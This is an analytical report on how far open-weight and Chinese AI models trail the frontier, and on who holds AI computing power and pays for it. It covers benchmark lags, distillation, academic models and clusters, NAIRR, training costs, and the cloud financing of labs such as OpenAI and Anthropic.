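CAISI put these scores on one scale with a method from exam design that treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both by fitting the formula to all the results at once. Because the method estimates difficulty as well as ability, it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. By this estimate, the odds that GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

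Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, and followers seem to do this more because they need to show that they have caught up. The LessWrong article *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate of the gap is too low for the same reason. Private tests are therefore a better guide to what a follower's model can do on new work.

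The gap also varies by skill, and governments have studied hacking most closely. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found that overall it was similar to a model six months older, and in cybersecurity to one four months older.

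An average lag can hide tasks that a trailing model cannot do at all. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 flaws in the browser software behind Chrome. The strongest closed models managed to run their own code, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 did so on none, though it completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

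| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026, same index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | 6 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
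| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026, public index | 3 months |

The organizations' estimates of the lag have moved in different directions over time. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew by a month, AISI's estimate for hacking shrank by two or three, and CAISI's fell from eight months to six, though that compares only two models released two months apart. The differences between methods are larger than any of these changes. Through 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight models seem to have stayed about three or four months behind on public tests and six or more on private ones, with no lasting trend. Chinese models as a group had a similar or slightly worse record. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives the average since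 2023.

The SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Are open models catching up* suggests why the gap keeps closing and reopening. A frontier lab finds a new way to make models much more useful and jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. On this view, the lag is the time others take to copy an advance, and it would stay fairly constant even while the models on both sides improved enormously.

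All of these estimates compare released models. The leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between labs is larger than the gap between their released models.

### How followers catch up

Companies behind the frontier have much less to spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers could not stay within a few months of the leading labs if performance depended only on compute.

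One answer is that followers train with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and that Grok 4, from five months earlier, took 5 × 10^26. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, and neither estimate includes the experiments before the main run, but a gap of over a hundredfold leaves a lot of room for error. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which scored higher, took about an eighth as much as Grok 4, or roughly 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2.

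Followers need less computation for training partly because of a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters. One of Alibaba's models has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, and the computation needed for training depends mainly on the smaller number. Closed labs can use the same design, so this alone can't explain why followers need less. Followers also learn from what others have already tried, so a lab six months behind can skip many of the failed experiments that frontier labs ran.

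The other method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model difficult questions and uses the good answers as training examples. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about the practice. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. That is a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of words used in a model's initial training. The examples are valuable because the answers are good, and the developer can reuse each answer after paying for it once.

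Distillation passes on only selected skills from the stronger model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied on it too heavily would end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs. So it helps a company follow closely but gives it no obvious way to overtake.

Accounts differ on how much of the catching up is due to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and the US government has accused Chinese companies of copying.

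Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed this partly on American labs' better defenses against distillation. If that is right, distillation mattered a good deal to at least one leading follower. The US also set new limits that month on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot expects that losing this access completely could double the time between its major releases, from six months to a year or more. Because its lag grows until each new release, that would add about six months to the lag at its longest. But restrictions also push followers toward more efficient methods. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November as well, and says a new design lets its 750 billion parameters perform like two to three trillion.

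### Fully open models

Anyone who uses an open-weight model still depends on a company's decision to publish it. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so others could in principle train it again. By Stanford HAI's count, only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code. Nonprofits and universities build the best-known fully open models and are the closest thing to academic competition the frontier labs still have.

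The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, makes the Olmo models. Its Olmo 3.1 Think, from December 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Stanford HAI reports that it did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report credits this solely to careful cleaning and selection of the training data, which seems too strong, since Ai2 also put the model through long reinforcement learning, in which a model practices problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The benchmark results also call for caution, because small models often come close to large ones on public tests and then fall behind on unfamiliar work, as DeepSeek's did in CAISI's tests. The result is still remarkable for an organization of Ai2's size. Epoch AI's list for 2025 credits Ai2 with one notable model.

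Marin, a project that began at Stanford in 2025, does its research in public and posts plans for experiments before running them. Its first model, with 8 billion parameters, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 standard tests, ten months after Meta released Llama 3.1. A version with 32 billion parameters followed in the autumn and performed almost as well as Google's slightly smaller open-weight model, Gemma 3. Marin's developers chose these comparisons, which are with open-weight models of similar size rather than the strongest closed models.

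The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and Switzerland's national supercomputing center released the language model Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than a thousand languages. They compared its performance with that of Llama 3, which Meta had released well over a year earlier. Llama was behind the best closed models, so Apertus was further from the frontier than the leading Chinese models were.

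The shortage of chips is only part of the explanation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little over 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and ProtT5-XXL used about the same fraction of the leading model's compute several years earlier. But Apertus used about 50% more compute than the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far stronger model released three months later. Unlike DeepSeek, the Swiss team chose to use about 40% non-English data and to leave out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if it had collected the pages before the objection. It also had less experience of post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. A university with a national supercomputer can now do a training run of DeepSeek's size, but it would also need DeepSeek's engineering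 to get a comparable model.

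## Who has the computing power

AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 in 2025, a billion times as much. That is an average of one doubling about every five months. Universities have far more computing power now than in 2012, but nowhere near a billion times more, which is the simplest reason so few of the largest models come from them.

### How fast the largest runs grow

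*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, doubling about every six months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of five times a year since 2020 for frontier language models alone, doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, these similar annual rates compound to growth of about 1,200 times and 3,100 times respectively.

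A developer can make a training run bigger by using more chips, better chips or more time. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year, while the length of the largest training runs rose by a factor of 1.4 a year. Run length will probably stop growing before the other two. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waited could use better chips and methods. At the current rate, the leading runs will reach that length in about 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in run size since 2018, so labs that want to keep up the pace will then have to add chips even faster.

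The last two years of the trend are the least certain. Grok 4, from July 2025, is the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. If growth had continued at five times a year, the leading run of December 2026 would be about ten times as big. Labs may well have done runs that large without publishing their size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions that there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so the current doubling time is partly an extrapolation.

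### Estimating what developers don't disclose

The most accurate of the three methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation* is to count the arithmetic, which needs only the model's design and the amount of training data. AlexNet took about 0.72 billion steps to process one photograph, each a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters took about twice as much arithmetic again. The team went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times, so the total was 0.72 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90, or about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Their two graphics cards could have done about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP in six days at full speed, so the estimate implies that they ran at a little under 30% of full speed, which is believable.

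If a developer describes only its hardware, analysts estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak that real runs achieve, typically 30% to 50%. OpenAI said training one of its 2020 image models took about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100, or the equivalent spread over many chips. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30% of peak the run took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

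When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, analysts can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is public, then find the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. This overestimates the compute of any lab that has found a more efficient method. Using such estimates as evidence that more compute raises scores would also be circular, and Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of such analyses.

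Epoch AI rates each estimate of training compute by how far off it could be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. The GPT-4 estimate is rated speculative, so the training run, usually put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, could have used anywhere from under 10^24 to over 6 × 10^26. Comparisons between two recent closed models are therefore weak evidence. The long-term trend is much less sensitive to such errors. Even if the Grok 4 estimate were off by a factor of 31 in either direction, the doubling time since AlexNet would be between 4.4 and 6.2 months.

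### How many chips the frontier labs use

A lab also needs chips for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total computing power that five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
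| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Analysis of its data centers |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI is the only lab that has published its power capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts per chip but has the peak speed of 2.5 H100s, so the same power would run GB200s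 equal to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mixture of chips resembles what Nvidia sold each year, which gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million. Because the two results are close, OpenAI's figure seems fairly trustworthy.

The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor is not an ideal source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because Amazon and Google designed many of its chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then, so the true total can't be very small.

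Google and Meta own their chips but don't say how many their labs get. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves its cloud-computing business, Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which is 1.58 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that Meta's lab uses about half of the company's 1.7 million running chips, plus some rented ones, but calls this split "pretty rough". The rest of Meta's chips mostly run the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

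Because of these uncertainties, nobody can say whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power, though Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI. The OpenAI figure also probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the figure by up to 25%. Anthropic's figure already includes the equivalent chips.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running, and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share rises to a little below half, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. Epoch AI also concluded in May that the share was "probably under half". The other chips were used for recommendation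 systems, smaller developers' work, open-weight models, and models for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

The labs' share is rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. In the May article, Epoch AI worked out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled their own every year while the total tripled. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry, so they would have to slow down unless the industry sped up a great deal. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows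 that the labs' recent growth has come partly from taking a bigger share, which can't go on for long.

### Who owns the chips

The companies that use AI chips don't always own them. Five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

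OpenAI and Anthropic still rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies. OpenAI now rents from Oracle and the smaller company CoreWeave as well as Microsoft. SpaceXAI mostly uses its own data centers.

Figures for how much computing power each company uses go out of date quickly because companies rent it to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first data center in Memphis, and part of the second. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic was using, so one contract can change the ranking of the labs. Competitors also supply each other. Anthropic depends on Google, and Google now rents from SpaceX. Which company has the most computing power for a frontier model therefore depends partly on whether owners use their chips or rent them out, and renting them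 out can pay better.

Ownership of AI computing power has shifted from the public sector to companies since 2019. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they defined as machines at least 1% as fast as the leading one at the time they started up. Companies owned less than 40% of the combined performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The fastest machine in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was SpaceXAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, and the fastest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of its speed. The speed of the leading public machines grew 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for company machines.

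The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and one large machine can noticeably change the shares. Governments also publicize their computers more than companies do, so companies probably owned more than 40% of capacity in 2019. Still, the fall in the public share is too large for missing data alone to explain.

Company-only teams were already training most of the large models from 2017, when governments still owned some of the fastest machines in the world. So a lack of public hardware can't fully explain why universities fell behind in the late 2010s. The government machines served many sciences, and researchers had to apply for time on them, while companies were more willing to devote a large machine's time to a single model. By 2025 the hardware gap was so wide that public institutions could not have matched companies through willingness alone.

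### What universities have

Most academics have access to only a handful of chips. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what they could use for a project. They could typically use one to eight chips for days, or sometimes weeks, at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A machine with eight of the older A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Some respondents waited two or three days for their turn, and longer before conference deadlines. In 41% of cases, the institution's cluster could not combine several machines on one job, which rules out large models however many chips the cluster has.

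The survey was small and recruited people through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, which may have attracted those with complaints. But Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what such equipment can do, and the results were better than many academics assume. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. With careful use of memory and faster software, four A100s could train it in an estimated 18 days, less than half the 41 days needed with standard settings. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 77 days on eight A100s. So an academic group willing to wait can train a model more than four times the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, but it can't do so often enough to try many variations, which most research requires.

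Computing clusters at American universities are growing by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry, according to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 50 universities. At those rates, university clusters would grow to 2.3 times their size in five years, national laboratories' to 6 times and industry's to 18 times. The industry figure looks low for AI, since Pilz and colleagues found that leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, or 170%.

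A few universities have much more. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) reported that the institute, which studies intelligence in brains and machines, planned to have 1,144 chips by spring 2026. Their stated peak speed equals that of about 900 H100s, if the institute gave the speed for low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI also uses to convert chips. One project can reserve almost 400 of the best chips without stopping everyone else's work, which the institute says very few universities can match.

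The University of Texas at Austin says it has the most AI computing power in academia. It has more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to UT Austin News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI*. More than 4,000 of them are Blackwell chips for Horizon, a supercomputer that the National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding for researchers across the country. If each Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, the university has roughly 11,000 H100-equivalents in total, or about 0.6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Swiss universities have a similar amount, with 10,000 H100s planned for a shared national program. That is a lot for a country of nine million people, and it helps explain how they could train Apertus.

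### The NAIRR pilot

The main American attempt to share computing power more widely is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR. The NSF and the White House science office started a pilot in January 2024 that gives selected researchers time on existing machines. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calculated that the original machines together were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s.

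That total was misleading because Summit, which was due to retire in October 2024, supplied 87.5% of it. The other machines together equaled only about 600 H100s. The pilot also received only part of each machine's time, because other scientists used them too. CSET calculated that the time set aside for AI came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That was enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, and the pilot had to divide it among many projects at six centers. These figures exclude later contributions, so the pilot's size after Summit closed is uncertain.

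*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. That is wide reach for its size, and the pilot suits projects that need a few dozen chips for a month. The NSF designed it to widen access rather than to produce a frontier model, which it can't do. Shared capacity also doesn't automatically go to those who have least. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version of the pilot, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas center that operates Horizon.

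### One cluster and six training runs

A university with 1,000 H100s, slightly more than Harvard's cluster amounts to, could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second if each chip ran at 40% of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. Dividing the total FLOP in a training run by that rate gives the time the run would take in seconds.

| Training run | Estimated size (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
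| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | about 1 second |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 19 months |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 6 × 10^25 | 5 years |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years |

The times hold only if the work divides perfectly among the chips, nothing breaks, and nobody else needs the cluster. They cover only the final run, not the experiments before it, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Real projects would therefore take longer. AlexNet's one second is theoretical, because nobody could spread so small a job over 1,000 chips. But the recent runs could take as little as half the time shown, because developers now do some training in 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 rows could be wrong by a factor of 31, which matters far more than the choice of 40%.

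Harvard's cluster could train DeepSeek-V3.2 in a little over four months if it ran nothing else. Horizon's 4,000 Blackwell chips could do a GPT-4-sized run in about two months, also with no other users. Grok 4, a 2025 model, needed far more computing power. Training it in three months would take about 160,000 H100s, which is consistent with the 200,000 chips Colossus had when SpaceXAI was preparing the model. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 40% of peak, could have trained Grok 4 in about eight days.

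## Who pays

Anyone who knows the size of a training run can estimate the cost of renting the chips. Grok 4 needed about 350 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers pay $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the run cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion. The same calculation gives $4 million to $9 million for DeepSeek-V3.2. A rich university could afford the DeepSeek run and a government could afford the Grok 4 run, but the final run is only a small part of what a lab spends.

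### From one training run to a whole budget

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed historical estimates of training costs. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and 2023, each among the ten largest of its time. The estimates include each run's electricity and the value its hardware lost during the run, since chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come out. By this method GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, though buying the hardware beforehand would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average, partly because large developers own their chips or rent them at a discount.

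On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the links between servers 17% and electricity 9%. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments and staff. Staff pay, including shares in the company, then accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, and electricity for 2% to 6%. The staff figures are the weakest because they depend on guesses about how much of their time the people listed on a paper spent on the model. Google listed 941 contributors for Gemini Ultra, the model for which staff made up the largest part of the total.

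The cost of the largest AI training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, and at that rate the largest would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. The earlier trend would have made it about 18 times as much. This slowdown may not be real, because labs disclose so little about their latest runs.

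Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run, but experiments have turned out to cost more than that. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of it on the final runs of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Without its video models, MiniMax's share is also about 12%. These totals include basic research and unreleased models, so they cover more than the development of one model. Still, a university that could afford a final run would need several times as much again for the experiments to decide what to train.

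If followers saved money mainly by skipping experiments, final training runs would make up a larger share of their research computing than they do of OpenAI's. MiniMax may fit that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

Epoch AI has also broken down the whole spending of three companies.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
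|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

The figures in the Anthropic column come from December 2025 press reports and are probably too low. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft of the company's prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public, put 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of that, close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion, so most of the undercount is in other expenses. All three companies, despite their difference in size, spent more on computing for research than on anything else.

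### Public and private money

Brookings reported that US civilian agencies spent about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021 and that the European Commission planned to spend $1.2 billion. In 2019, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, over 100 times the two public budgets combined. In drug research, by contrast, companies and public or nonprofit funders paid roughly equal shares for decades.

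The $340 billion is a poor measure of research, though, because a total that large must include a lot of ordinary business. The comparison with DeepMind is fairer, since most of DeepMind's budget paid for research.

Public budgets have grown since then, but much more slowly than the labs' spending. The White House asked Congress for about $3.3 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal year 2025. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, which R&D World found was more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent. Brookings mentions a proposal to give NAIRR, the shared national research resource, $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

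The largest figures for private AI spending far exceed what companies spend on research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected capital spending on AI for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and companies have since raised their spending plans. Much of this money pays for data centers used to answer customers' questions, choose advertisements or run other firms' software, and some goes to leases, power contracts and upkeep.

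The five frontier labs use perhaps 40% to 50% of the world's AI chips, and about 60% of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training. If the other labs split theirs the same way, 24% to 30% of the world's AI computing would go to frontier research. That share of the $700 billion private total is about $170 billion to $210 billion. This estimate is probably still too high, because some of the money pays for capacity that won't open for years, but it is at least 50 times the federal request.

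### Investment that returns as cloud bills

A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost more than $70 billion. OpenAI instead rented computing power, paying about $16 billion that year. But in their early years, the independent labs' revenue did not cover even the rent, and much of the money for it came from the companies that owned the data centers.

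OpenAI first had to change its legal form, because a nonprofit can't sell shares. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, saying this would let it "rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent". The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to run its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. By 2023 Microsoft had promised about $13 billion, a large part of it reportedly as credits for Azure rather than cash.

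In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The change removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft received about 27%. In the same deal OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

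Amazon's deal with Anthropic shows how the money returns:

1. Amazon buys part of Anthropic. It invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 it agreed to invest $5 billion more, with up to $20 billion to follow.
2. Anthropic promises to buy computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The minimum is now $110 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity.
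3. As Amazon brings the capacity into service, Anthropic pays for it, and Amazon records the payments as sales.
4. Amazon keeps its stake, which gains value as Anthropic grows. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026).

AWS's operating margin was 37.7% in that quarter. Suppose Amazon invests $1 billion and Anthropic spends all of it at AWS. If Anthropic is as profitable as the average AWS customer, serving it costs Amazon about $620 million, so Amazon in effect pays that much for a $1 billion stake. Amazon gets this discount only if it had no other buyer for the capacity. When chips are scarce, Amazon could have sold the same computing time to someone else, so the stake costs it the full $1 billion.

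Other suppliers have made similar deals. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services. Nvidia gains because Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips to supply those services. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. Broadcom, which helps to design Google's chips, finances part of Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes. Interest on them compounds at 9% a year instead of falling due in cash, so an unpaid balance would double in about eight years.

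Critics call such arrangements circular, since an investor can pay for its own sales growth. That describes Anthropic fairly well in 2025, when it spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure but had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, and investors had to cover the difference. It describes 2026 less well, because Anthropic's business brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. Customers were paying the cloud bills by then. OpenAI's arrangement was also less circular by 2025, when it paid Microsoft more than Microsoft had promised to invest by 2023. The payments made up close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, though some of the money was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than rent.

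### Revenue and losses

| | Revenue | Spending on computing | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $16 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.6 billion |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later. Revenue had grown 14-fold to $16.3 billion, while Anthropic had fixed much of the computing cost in advance. In the third quarter, computing rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. That increase and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations helped turn a profit into a small operating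 loss.

OpenAI was still losing heavily, with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November 2026. Its revenue isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the part the cloud company keeps. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that this makes Anthropic look larger than companies that count only their own share.

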